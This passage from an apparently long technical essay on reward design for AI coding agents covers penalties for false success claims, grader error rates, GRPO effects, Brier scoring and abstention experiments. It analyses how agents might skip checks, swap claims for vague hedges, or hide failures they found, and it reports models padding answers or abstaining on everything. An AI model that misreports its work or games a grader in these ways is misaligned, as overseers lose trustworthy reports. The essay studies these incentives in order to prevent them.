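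λ < (1 − a − c/p)/f − 1.

Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of true successes. For the agent that is 90% confident and gets no credit for admitting failure, the ceiling on the penalty is about 17.9. If the detection rate is 0.1, running the tests is the best option only for penalties between 14 and 17.9. Below 14 the agent claims success without running them, and above 17.9 it reports failure without running them. Once the penalty passes 19, even an agent that is certain of its work does better to report failure.

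The result also depends on the agent's confidence. At 99% confidence, the floor (59) is above the ceiling (18), so no penalty makes checking the best option. The agent claims completion without checking until the penalty reaches about 18.8, then gives up without checking.

Some penalty will work only if the grader flags false claims sufficiently more often than true ones. Combining the floor and the ceiling gives

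d/f > [1 − a + c/(1 − p)]/[1 − a − c/p].

With no credit and a checking cost of 0.05, the required ratio is about 1.6 at 90% confidence and 6.3 at 99%. The grader in the example has a ratio of 2, which is enough for the 90% confident agent but not for the 99% confident one. Either of two improvements to the grader would help more than any change to the penalty. Raising its detection rate to 0.5 would widen the first agent's penalty range to 2–17.9 and give the second a range of 11–18. Cutting wrongful flags to 1% instead would widen the first agent's range to 14–93 and give the second a range of 59–94.

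The ceiling has a close parallel in law. Polinsky and Shavell note in their survey that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence because they shrink the difference between the expected fine for breaking the law and for obeying it. They also note that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities in which they might be wrongly convicted. Similarly, penalizing an agent for true claims of success can discourage it from making them.

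*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) reaches a similar result for institutions such as lenders that audit what applicants tell them. In its model, more auditing catches more fakes but also flags more honest applicants. Accuracy is highest at the level of auditing that just deters faking. Beyond that level, extra audits only hurt honest applicants, who eventually stop applying. The paper calls this an over-penalization trap. The advice to use the least deterrence that works needs care here, because those applicants know whether they qualify, while an agent may need to run tests to learn whether it completed the task. In the example with a detection rate of 0.1, following the advice literally would set the penalty just above 9. The agent would then admit failures it already knew about but never run the tests that could reveal others.

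### Unreliable tests also put a ceiling on the penalty

The agent's own check can be wrong even if the grader never is. Suppose that running the tests misses a share m of failures but never fails correct work. An agent that runs them and gets a pass will sometimes make a false claim in good faith and pay the penalty. With accurate grading and no admission credit, checking is best when

c/[(1 − p)(1 − m)] < λ < (p − c)/[(1 − p)m].

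If the tests miss 20% of failures, this range runs from 0.625 to 42.5 for the 90% confident agent. The lower limit is slightly higher than the 0.5 for perfect tests because each run catches fewer failures. Perfect tests have no upper limit, but here work that passes still has a 2.2% chance of being wrong, and a large enough penalty makes that risk not worth taking.

The ceiling of 42.5 drops quickly as confidence falls. At 50% confidence, the agent checks its work only if the penalty is between 0.125 and 4.5. At 99%, the range is 6.25–470. These ranges don't overlap, so no single penalty can make the agent check both the work it is unsure of and the work it is nearly certain of. With perfect tests, any penalty above 5 would make it check both. Raising a uniform penalty would not solve this problem, but better tests or a penalty that depends on the task would help.

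The ceiling that Wang and colleagues prove for an imperfect verifier has the same cause, but their check is right with probability r whether the remembered fact is true or false. Their agent has a fixed initial belief about the fact, can run only one check, and cannot repair anything. Their loss from acting on a false fact corresponds to 1 + λ here, and their loss from abstaining corresponds to 1 − a.

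With r = 0.8, the result gives a range of about 2.9–33.5 for the penalties that make testing worthwhile in the running example. This is narrower than 0.625–42.5 because these tests also fail 20% of correct work. A failed test is then weak evidence of an error, since 69% of failures are false alarms. Below a penalty of 2.25, the agent would claim success even after a failed test, and above 36, it would not claim success even after a pass. Even a free test would be useless to the agent outside those limits, and the checking cost narrows the range at both ends.

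The proof assumes that an error always incurs the loss. If the grader catches only a fraction d of false claims and never flags a true one, d(1 + λ) replaces 1 + λ. At a detection rate of 0.1, the range for λ rises from 2.9–33.5 to roughly 38–344. The one-sided calculation, which gives a much lower floor, better describes a test suite that misses many bugs but seldom fails correct code.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A policy that ran every check it could before acting cut harmful actions from 19% to 6%. But it carried out only 55% of the safe actions, and its task success rate was 11%, against 35.5% for a policy that never checked. The policy also abstained when it had no usable check for a fact, so wrong check results may account for only part of these losses.

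All these errors can occur together. If the grader catches 10% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, and the agent's tests miss 20% of failures, the range for the 90% confident agent shrinks from 14–17.9 to about 15.3–17.5. A developer who doesn't know the error rates precisely is unlikely to set a penalty within that range.

### Can a severe penalty replace good detection?

If a grader never flags true claims, the penalty λ and the detection rate d affect both thresholds only through the product d(1 + λ). The agent admits known failures when this product exceeds 1 − a, and checks its work when it exceeds 1 − a + c/(1 − p). With no credit for admitting failure, a penalty of 2 with a detection rate of 0.5 has the same effect on the 90% confident agent as a penalty of 14 with a rate of 0.1, or 149 with a rate of 0.01. Detection costs money, while raising the penalty only requires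 changing a number in the reward function, so by this calculation alone, a weak grader with a severe penalty would be the less expensive choice.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) makes this argument about law enforcement. If offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, lowering the chance of conviction and raising the punishment in proportion saves money on police and courts without changing the number of offenses. Society's total loss is then smallest when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the punishment is very high.

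Wrongful flags are one reason not to copy this. If 5% of true successes are flagged, the required ratio of 1.6 means that the detection rate must be at least about 8% for the 90% confident agent, whatever the penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will still choose the highest penalty allowed and the least detection, while a planner who counts that harm will choose a moderate penalty. When the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the planner should respond to a stronger temptation to cheat by increasing detection, not the penalty.

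Punishing every offense severely also removes the extra incentive to avoid the worst ones, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence. For example, a kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence has less to lose by killing the victim. If a false claim about code formatting drew the same penalty as a false claim about a database backup, the penalty would give the agent no more reason to check the backup than the formatting.

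Offenders also may not respond to the average punishment. Becker cites data on seven US felonies for which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment, and infers that offenders like risk. A model in training has no taste for risk in this sense, but the training method can also make the chance of a penalty matter more than its size.

GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task it can't solve. It admits failure in four, earning 0 for each, and falsely claims success in the other four. If the grader has a 10% chance of catching each false claim, it catches none in 66% of such groups. Each false claim then gets an advantage of +1, and each admission gets −1. When the grader catches one false claim, that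 claim gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether the penalty is 9 or 99, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. The groups with no caught claims outweigh the others, so training makes false claims more common at any penalty.

At a detection rate of 0.5, the grader misses all four claims in only 6% of groups, and a penalty of 9 makes false claims rarer. A developer who uses standard GRPO cannot make up for poor detection by raising the penalty. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation would restore the thresholds at low detection rates too, although learning from rare, very large penalties would be noisy.

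### Auditing admissions

Credit for admissions creates a temptation of its own. An agent could report that a task can't be done and collect the credit without trying. Suppose that honest work on a solvable task costs the agent e in effort, so that success nets 1 − e. The developer audits a share σ of admissions and pays nothing for those that turn out to be false. If the audits make no mistakes, a false admission averages a(1 − σ), and honest work is better when

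a(1 − σ) < 1 − e.

Suppose an agent nets a reward of 0.5 for fixing a bug, after subtracting the cost of effort, and earns 0.6 for admitting failure. Without audits, the agent does better by giving up. Auditing 20% of admissions reduces the average reward for a false one to 0.48, just below the reward for fixing the bug. If the bug is harder and fixing it nets only 0.2, the developer must audit more than two thirds of admissions or lower the credit for them. Hochberg (2026) includes this audit condition in the model in *Fixed or just hidden?* and also warns that penalties under imperfect detection can favor failures that are harder to notice.

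The condition assumes that the agent knows the task is solvable. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, and loses nothing by abandoning an impossible task, trying the easier bug averages 0.25. An admission averages 0.54 with 20% audits, because audits don't reduce the credit when the task is impossible. Auditing every admission would only lower that average to 0.3, so the credit itself is too high. Even with full audits, it would have to fall below 0.5 before the agent tried the bug.

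The developer can also penalize false admissions, which allows fewer audits. If an admission earns a credit of 0.6 and honest work nets 0.5, auditing 5% of admissions is enough when a false one loses more than 1.4. With audits of only 1%, the loss must exceed 9.4. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same relationship for offenders who falsely say they can't afford a fine: the best penalty for the false excuse is the original fine divided by the probability of an audit. But this penalty brings back the problem of wrongful flags. If auditors sometimes mistake an impossible task for a solvable one, they will penalize some honest admissions, which makes false success claims relatively more attractive.

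Tasks built from a fix that a person has already made are known to be solvable, so auditing them takes little work. But an agent can make a real attempt at a solvable task, fail, and honestly admit it. An audit that checks only whether the task was solvable would deny the agent credit for that admission. With a 20% audit rate, its average credit falls from 0.6 to 0.48. At a detection rate of 0.1, this raises the penalty for a false claim of completion needed to make the agent admit failure from 3 to 4.2. To avoid this, the audit also has to check the agent's record for a genuine attempt.

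## Why a penalty can produce vaguer claims

A penalty for false success claims applies only to statements that can turn out to be false. An agent that has written a bug fix can avoid a penalty of any size by reporting that "the changes are in place and should work" instead of claiming that the bug is fixed. If the fix fails, the grader finds nothing false in the report, because the changes are in place and "should" allows for failure.

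Let v be the reward for such a report. Suppose for now that v is the same whether the work is right or wrong, as it would be if a language model rated only the wording. Suppose also that the grader can read the test log, and treats a vague report as a false claim if the agent had already seen a test fail. An agent that checks then has to report the result truthfully, so checking still averages p + (1 − p)a − c. A vague report without any checking is better when

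v > p + (1 − p)a − c.

The penalty λ does not appear, because neither of these two options ever leads to a false claim. It matters only for the unchecked claim, which the vague report beats when

λ > (p − v)/(1 − p).

With v = 0.7, a checking cost of 0.05 and no admission credit, the average rewards are:

| Prior confidence | Claim, no penalty | Claim, penalty of 1 | Check | Vague report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
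| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.7 |

The 90% confident agent never writes the vague report, so a penalty above 0.5 still makes it run the tests. The 60% confident agent writes the vague report at every penalty, including zero. The 72% confident agent claims success when there is no penalty but switches to the vague report once the penalty passes about 0.07, so in this case the penalty causes the vagueness.

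The developer could get the 60% confident agent to run its tests by cutting v below 0.55 or raising the admission credit above 0.375. Letting the agent repair failures would also work. If finding a failure is worth 0.6 to the agent because it can usually fix the problem, running the tests yields an average of 0.79.

### When hidden tests grade the work behind a vague report

The usual hidden tests score only the patch, so a vague report doesn't change the reward, and v equals p. Suppose a developer adds a penalty for false success claims and changes nothing else. The vague report then earns more on average than the unchecked claim at any penalty above zero. It also earns more than checking, which averages p − c, at every level of confidence. Unless the agent can repair the problems it finds, the penalty gives it a reason to change "fixed" to "should be fixed" but no reason to run the tests.

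A small deduction for vague wording fixes this. If the reward for a vague report about work that passes is 1 − h instead of 1, the average reward is p(1 − h), and checking is better when h > c/p. If checking lowers the agent's net reward by c = 0.05, the deduction must exceed 0.056 for the 90% confident agent and 0.083 for the 60% confident one. A deduction of 0.1 is enough for any agent that is more than 50% confident, as long as the penalty is large enough to rule out unchecked claims. However, the grader has to recognize vague wording, which is harder than running tests.

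Vague claims also hide how confident an agent is. An agent that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure can both write "should work", so a developer can't tell which patch to look at first. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, describe a related argument that Corts (2014) makes about advertising. When it is expensive to find out how good a product is, society may prefer that firms make speculative claims, even though some turn out to be false, and too severe a penalty deters those claims. *Regulating Product Communication* models fines on false product claims and finds that low fines are always worse than none, and that high fines improve welfare only if truthful disclosure is inexpensive.

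### Removing the middle option

A developer could also refuse to accept vague reports. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, studies this remedy for human advisers. In the model, the adviser wants the same decision as his employer but bears the whole burden of investigating, so he investigates too little.

In his worked example, the world is in one of two extreme states, with probability 3/8 each, or in a middle state, with probability 1/4. Each state has its own best action, which loses nothing. Taking the middle action in an extreme state loses 4, as does taking an extreme action in the middle state. Taking one extreme's action in the other extreme loses 16. The adviser and the employer each suffer these losses.

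An adviser who hasn't investigated takes the safe middle action and loses 3 on average. One who has investigated loses nothing, so investigating is worth up to 3 to an adviser. If the employer bans the middle action, the uninformed adviser has to gamble on an extreme action and loses 7 on average. The informed adviser loses only 1, because the right action is unavailable in just one state. Investigating is then worth up to 6.

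The ban also hurts both people, who lose 4 whenever the middle action was the right one. With that loss included, Szalay finds that the ban helps when investigating costs between 3 and 4. Below 3, the adviser would investigate without the ban, and above 4, both people are better off staying uninformed and taking the middle action. When the adviser also responds to money, penalizing the middle action works better for the employer than banning it.

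The vague report is the coding agent's middle action. Without that option, the 60% confident agent in the table has to choose among an unchecked claim, a check and an admission, and a penalty above 0.125 makes it check. But some work falls between "done" and "not done." If an agent has finished four of five requirements, or has written a deployment script it cannot run, a grader that accepts only those two answers forces it to leave out what the developer most needs to know.

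Szalay's logic also applies to credit for admissions, since an admission is a safe option for an agent that hasn't checked its work. But here a developer can often distinguish "I ran the tests and they fail" from "I have not run the tests", and can give more credit for the first.

### Hiding a failure that the agent has found

Suppose that the grader can't read the test log, and that v is again 0.7 regardless of the state of the work. The 60% confident agent can run its tests, claim success if they pass, and write the vague report if they fail. This averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.83, compared with 0.7 for writing the vague report immediately. So the agent runs the tests but never reports failures. Having to report failures would make its reports more honest, but would also give it less reason to test. If the grader can read the log, the agent has to admit what it finds, so it doesn't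 run the tests.

A duty to disclose has the same effect on the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model of product risks. Without the duty, a firm that finds a danger can keep quiet, because buyers can't distinguish it from a firm that never looked. Firms therefore test more, which also turns up more good news for them to publish, so society can be better off without the duty. Polinsky and Shavell contrast this with a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which testing is free. There, firms always test, and they publish every result even without a duty to disclose, because buyers know that testing is free and don't take silence to mean that a firm never looked. Tests that are easy to run thus make agents more willing to check and make a vague report more suspicious.

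Less testing is not always worse. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that people who may keep their findings private have too strong an incentive to investigate, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. A Harvard Law School summary gives the example of an owner who might hire a surveyor before a sale. If he has no duty to disclose, he can use a good finding to raise the price and ignore a bad one, so he pays for surveys that aren't worth their cost. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that the duty no longer produces the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers before investigating. A coding agent is closer to this position, because it wrote the code and may already have some indication of where it is weak.

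In Dahm and colleagues' model, a regulator may catch and fine firms that suppress test results. Stricter enforcement reduces suppression but also reduces testing, including tests whose results the firms would have published honestly. This is partly because buyers think better of a firm that has published nothing if the regulator looks and finds nothing hidden, so the firm gains less from testing. Extra monitoring can leave society worse off even when it costs nothing. Similarly, if a developer spot-checks test logs, users may start to trust the vague reports that pass.

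Hidden tests can avoid much of this problem for coding agents. The agent hides failures because a vague report earns 0.7 even when the work is wrong. If hidden tests determine the reward and a vague report about failed work earns nothing, even a small credit for admitting failure makes admission the better choice. The deduction for vagueness on successful work then gives the agent a reason to check whether its work succeeded. The problem returns if the tests miss failures.

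### Vague messages in place of lies

People switch from lies to vagueness when they have the choice. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) had 96 participants play 21 rounds of a game in changing pairs. In each round, a leader learned whether a joint project had a low, middle or high value. The leader then decided whether to contribute and, in two of the game's three versions, sent a message about the value. The follower saw the leader's decision and any message before choosing whether to contribute.

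The middle value was the awkward one. Both players earned more if both contributed than if neither did, but each could earn a little more by letting the other contribute alone. A leader who wanted the follower to join in therefore had a reason to hide the truth. In one version, leaders had to name a single value. In another, they could also name several values or leave the message blank. These were the messages they sent when the value was in the middle:

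| Message | Only precise messages possible | Vague messages possible |
|---|---|---|
| Precise and false | 72% | 32% |
| Precise and true | 28% | 28% |
| Vague or blank | not possible | 40% |

Vague messages replaced lies, and the share of precise, true messages did not change. The experimenters imposed no penalty for lying, so the leaders were probably vague because they were reluctant to lie. A penalty on an agent's false claims would also favor vague claims over lies, but this result gives no reason to expect more admissions that a task is incomplete.

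Followers could have inferred that a vague message was usually a bad sign, because leaders with a high value named it in 78% of cases. But when the leader contributed, followers also contributed after 79% of blank messages and 71% of messages that read "middle or high", compared with 87% of messages that named the high value. These differences were not statistically significant. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports a similar result from another experiment, in which many people were not sceptical enough about information that others withheld unless they got repeated feedback. A user or a model grader that reads "should work" as good news makes the same mistake, which keeps v high.

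### What language models do when training penalizes factual errors

Two experiments on question answering show how models avoid errors without learning more facts. In both, the model writes a long answer, and a grader splits it into claims and checks each one.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise. They expected this to encourage answers with little detail, so they also deducted up to 0.2 points for missing detail. Adding a claim could therefore gain the model at most 0.2 points but lose it the full point. The grader's instructions also exempted opinions and disclaimers from verification, so a hedge could never count as an error.

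Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B made 22.6 claims per answer on LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers. Training with a grader that looked only at the final answer cut this to 11.2 and raised the share of correct claims from 90% to 96%. The average answer had about two fewer false claims and more than nine fewer true ones. On FactScore, where the model writes short biographies, claims fell from 16.6 to 5.2 per answer and the correct share rose from 29% to 52%. Part of that drop came from the trained model declining to answer about 30% of the FactScore questions. A second model, MiMo-7B, also gave shorter answers, and its claims per answer on LongFact fell from 23.3 to 15.9.

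Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that models can also avoid errors by becoming less relevant. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. They went on to train Llama 3.1 8B with several combinations of three rewards: precision, which is the share of claims that are supported; detail, which depends on the number of supported claims; and relevance, which a language model judged by comparing the answer with one from the original model. These are averages over six sets of questions:

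| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and makes far more supported claims than the original model, yet a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred its answers only 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had padded them with true but general statements that were barely relevant to the question.

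The two experiments had different results for length. Chen and colleagues write that optimizing for factuality alone can shorten answers, but their precision-only model made more supported claims than the original. The formula for precision may be the reason, since it divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so a single correct claim scores 0.5 and fifty correct claims score 0.98. Wang, Yang and colleagues' rule mostly discouraged additional claims, and their models wrote less. How a model becomes less informative evidently depends on details of the reward.

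Both groups trained models to answer questions, not agents to report on their own work. They counted claims rather than hedging words such as "should". The experiments are good evidence that training leads models to give answers a grader can't fault, but they give no estimate of how often a penalty would turn "fixed" into "should be fixed".

### Itemized reports

A developer can ask the agent to list every requirement and mark each one "done and tested", "done but not tested" or "not done". The agent then can't cover the whole task with one reassuring sentence, and the developer doesn't have to judge whether a paragraph is too vague.

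Itemizing also helps the agent decide which requirements to check. Suppose a task has five requirements, each worth 1 point. Each false claim deducts 1 point, and each check deducts 0.05. The agent is 98% sure it met four of the requirements and 60% sure it met the fifth. Checking the fifth prevents an average loss of 0.4 points, compared with 0.02 for each of the others, so the agent should check only the fifth.

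"Done but not tested" is a middle option whose effect depends on its reward. If it earns a flat 0.7, it has the same effect as the vague report. If it earns 0.9 when the work turns out to be right and nothing otherwise, checking earns more on average for any agent that is over 50% confident. The status also lets agents hand over useful work that a stricter form would lose. In the data migration, where the only reliable check lowers the reward by 0.5, the 40% confident agent would average 0.36 by handing over the script as untested. Without that option, it would report failure and earn nothing.

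The form needs a complete list of requirements, which open-ended tasks rarely have. If the agent writes the list itself, it can leave out the difficult item. The agent can also mark an item "tested" on the basis of a weak test. A log can confirm that the agent ran a command, but a test that runs the new function once without checking the result would pass even if the result were wrong.

### Treating silence as a claim of completion

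Under this rule, if a report doesn't clearly mark a requirement as unfinished, the grader treats that requirement as claimed complete. A vague report then averages p − (1 − p)λ, the same as an unchecked claim, so the agent gains nothing by being vague. The 60% confident agent will run its tests at any penalty above 0.125. The rule also covers gaps that agents don't mention, which Smyth and colleagues class as misleading.

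The rule has to apply whether or not the agent knew about the gap, or it will again reward the agent for not looking. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that a seller with a duty to disclose can likewise avoid liability by never acquiring the information.

Explicit claims may also become rarer. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model firms that investors can sue for withholding bad news, and find that this risk leads firms to disclose less good news. An agent could likewise stop describing what it tested, since it would get the full reward for completion without doing so. This would not hurt a grader, but a user who reads a short report would not know whether silence meant "tested and working" or "never opened". An agent that is punished whenever it describes a gap loosely may also pad its reports with caveats.

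It is also hard for the grader to separate useful admissions from vague ones. "I could not confirm this on Windows" is useful, "this may need further testing" is close to meaningless, and many sentences fall between the two. When the grader mistakes an honest partial report for a claim of success, it wrongly penalizes the agent, which gives the agent less reason to make such admissions.

### Credit for specific detail

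A developer could reward detail instead of penalizing its absence. The factuality experiments suggest this works poorly when the reward for detail depends only on the number of claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced their deduction for thin answers with a score for the number of claims relative to the original model. The answers got longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three sets of long questions. They also tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. That barely increased the number of claims, possibly because the judge kept preferring the shorter and more accurate answers.

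Chen and colleagues had more success by rewarding relevance. Their precision-and-relevance model made 29.0 supported claims per answer. Adding a small weight on detail raised this to 32.8, and the judge still preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 51.8% of the time. With ten times that weight, unsupported claims rose from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer, and the judge preferred the resulting answers less than half the time.

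A coding agent can easily add true but useless details, such as the names of the files it edited and the number of lines it changed. A better rule would reward only details that are relevant to a requirement and match the log, such as which test the agent ran and what the test printed. Even then, a report can describe nine passing tests and leave out the tenth. Rewarding detail makes a report easier to check, but the developer still needs to penalize omissions. If a language model judges relevance, confident wording may also sway it, as it swayed the judges in Advani's study.

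### Stating a probability

An agent could also state its uncertainty as a number. "I am 70% sure that the bug is fixed" is as modest as "should work", but a grader can score it. The Brier rule, a standard way to score forecasts, subtracts the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the work is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add this to the ordinary reward for being correct:

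reward = outcome − (q − outcome)².

Suppose an agent's fix has a 70% chance of being right. If the agent states 70%, it scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when the fix works and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 when it fails, for an average of 0.49. If it states 100%, it scores 1 or −1, for an average of 0.4. If it states 50%, it averages 0.45. Overstating or understating the true probability always lowers the average. Stating 100% scores the same as an unqualified success claim with a penalty of 1 for being wrong, and stating 0% about failed work scores 0, the same as admitting failure when admissions get no credit.

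An agent that states its true confidence averages p². If it runs perfect tests first, it can state 100% or 0% and be right each time, which averages p − c. Checking is therefore better when

p(1 − p) > c.

If checking lowers the score by 0.05, this holds for any confidence between about 5% and 95%. The 60% confident agent, which wrote a vague report at every penalty, now averages 0.36 if it states its confidence and 0.55 if it checks.

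The most confident agents still skip the tests. To make a 99% confident agent check, the developer would have to multiply the Brier term by about 5, which is close to the penalty of 5 that the same agent needed before. But a weight above 1 can reward deliberately wrong work. With a weight of 5, an agent that can't check and is less than 80% confident would earn more by handing in work it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their equally weighted version never rewards this, because when probabilities are stated honestly, the answer most likely to be correct always has the highest average reward.

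The reward was tested on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. Many of the questions were missing some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, was 0.37 after ordinary training with a binary reward and 0.03 with the Brier term. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On mathematics problems, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

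The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues tested the models trained on the paragraph questions on six unfamiliar question sets, and the gap was 0.46 after binary training and 0.21 after training with the Brier term. A developer who trained an agent on bug fixes could not assume that it would be right 70% of the time when it reported 70% confidence on a data migration.

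These models answered from what they had read or knew and had no tests to run, so the experiment shows that the reward makes stated confidence more accurate, but not whether it makes agents check their work. An agent whose patches work 70% of the time can be perfectly calibrated without checking any of them, by writing "70%" on every one. If running the tests lowers its reward by 0.25, the agent averages 0.45 when it checks and 0.49 when it states 70% without checking, so it earns more by leaving the tests to the user.

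## Experiments that penalise errors and allow abstention

If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, Chow's rule is to answer only when the probability of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ). In experiments with such rewards, models have mostly become more cautious as the penalty rose, but in some runs they stopped answering altogether, even when they could get the question right.

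### Six penalties on the same puzzles

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. In each puzzle, five to seven islanders make statements, and the model has to work out who is lying. They prompted the model to write "I don't know" if it was not confident.

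They repeated the training with six different penalties on the same 80,000 puzzles. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty keeps its full effect.

| Penalty | Chow's threshold | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | about 15% | almost none |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 50%, 67% and 83% | under 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
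| 10 | 91% | under 1% | about 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | 95% | none | all puzzles |

At a penalty of 10, the model at first abstained too often, declining 97% of the easy puzzles about a quarter of the way through training. By the end it declined only about 10% of them, while still declining nearly all the hard ones. It had kept its ability to solve the easy puzzles even while it was abstaining on them.

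The model trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered, although a better policy existed. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered, well above the 95% threshold for a penalty of 20. Under that higher penalty, it scores an average of about 0.56 per puzzle, while a model that always abstains scores 0.

The penalty for unfinished answers probably contributed. Before training, the model ran past the length limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. Each unfinished answer lost 1.5λ, which is 30 points at the highest penalty. Giving up immediately therefore scored far higher than trying, and the model may have stopped trying before it learned to finish in time.

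### Harder questions and the predicted threshold

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model trained without a penalty almost never abstains. The last column below shows how often it solved the problems that each of the other models mostly declined.

| Penalty | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Unpenalized model's accuracy on declined problems |
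|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 34% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 75% |

A penalty of 1 cut errors by almost half and lowered the rate of correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered the error rate by another 2.5 points, but it also lowered the rate of correct answers by 19 points.

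The last column is consistent with Chow's rule, since every figure is below the threshold in its row. The accuracy of the answers the models did give is a weaker test, because even the unpenalized model's accuracy, 89%, is above the thresholds for penalties of 1, 2 and 5.

These averages don't show each model's exact threshold for answering rather than abstaining, and training did not set that threshold precisely. At a penalty of 5, the model trained with a penalty of 2 scored slightly higher (0.571) than the model trained with a penalty of 5 (0.561). At a penalty of 2, the model trained with a penalty of 1 also scored slightly higher than the one trained with a penalty of 2.

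In a third experiment, Qwen3-1.7B answered multiple-choice medical questions and got only about half right without a penalty. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it answered 54%, 21% and 7% of the questions, with accuracies of 59%, 76% and 87% on those it answered, all above the corresponding thresholds. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6% of the questions. Abstaining may have been right, because the threshold is 91% and none of the medical models reached that accuracy. The model trained at a penalty of 5 would average about −0.03 points per question if each error lost 10 points.

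### Penalties stated in the prompt

Training would be unnecessary if models responded to a penalty stated in their instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 already trained models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

On grade-school mathematics, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of them abstained, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. Some models responded to the penalty on a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of these with no stated penalty and on 21% with a 100-point penalty.

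In one transcript, DeepSeek-V3 noted that a question was ambiguous, mentioned the 5-point penalty and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then gave an incorrect number instead.

These models are several generations old. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but still far too little.

A developer who wants different penalties for different tasks needs one model that can adjust to each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on MATH at five penalties, stating the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the single model trained at all five, so the changing penalty seems to have acted largely as noise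 during training.

### Why training gets stuck on the fallback

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigate why a model may give up entirely. In their setup, a success earns 1, an error earns 0 and a fallback earns something in between. The fallback can be abstaining, undoing changes or handing the task to someone else. Its reward is the admission credit *a*, and errors carry no penalty, so Chow's threshold is *a*. A fallback reward of 0.5 gives the same threshold as an error penalty of 1, and a reward of 0.8 gives the same threshold as a penalty of 4.

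GRPO and similar methods, known as policy gradients, try to increase the average reward, which here is

P(success) + a × P(fallback).

They learn by comparing attempts that ended differently, so they have almost nothing to compare if a model falls back on nearly every attempt. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected update shrinks at least in proportion to the share of attempts with any other outcome. Training therefore does almost nothing to move a model that falls back 99.9% of the time towards solving tasks, even if solving them would earn a higher reward.

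Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

(1 − a) × log P(success) + a × log P(no error).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this score becomes very poor as successes disappear. In practice, GracefulRL divides most of the credit for success by the number of successes in the group, so each success counts for much more when successes are rare.

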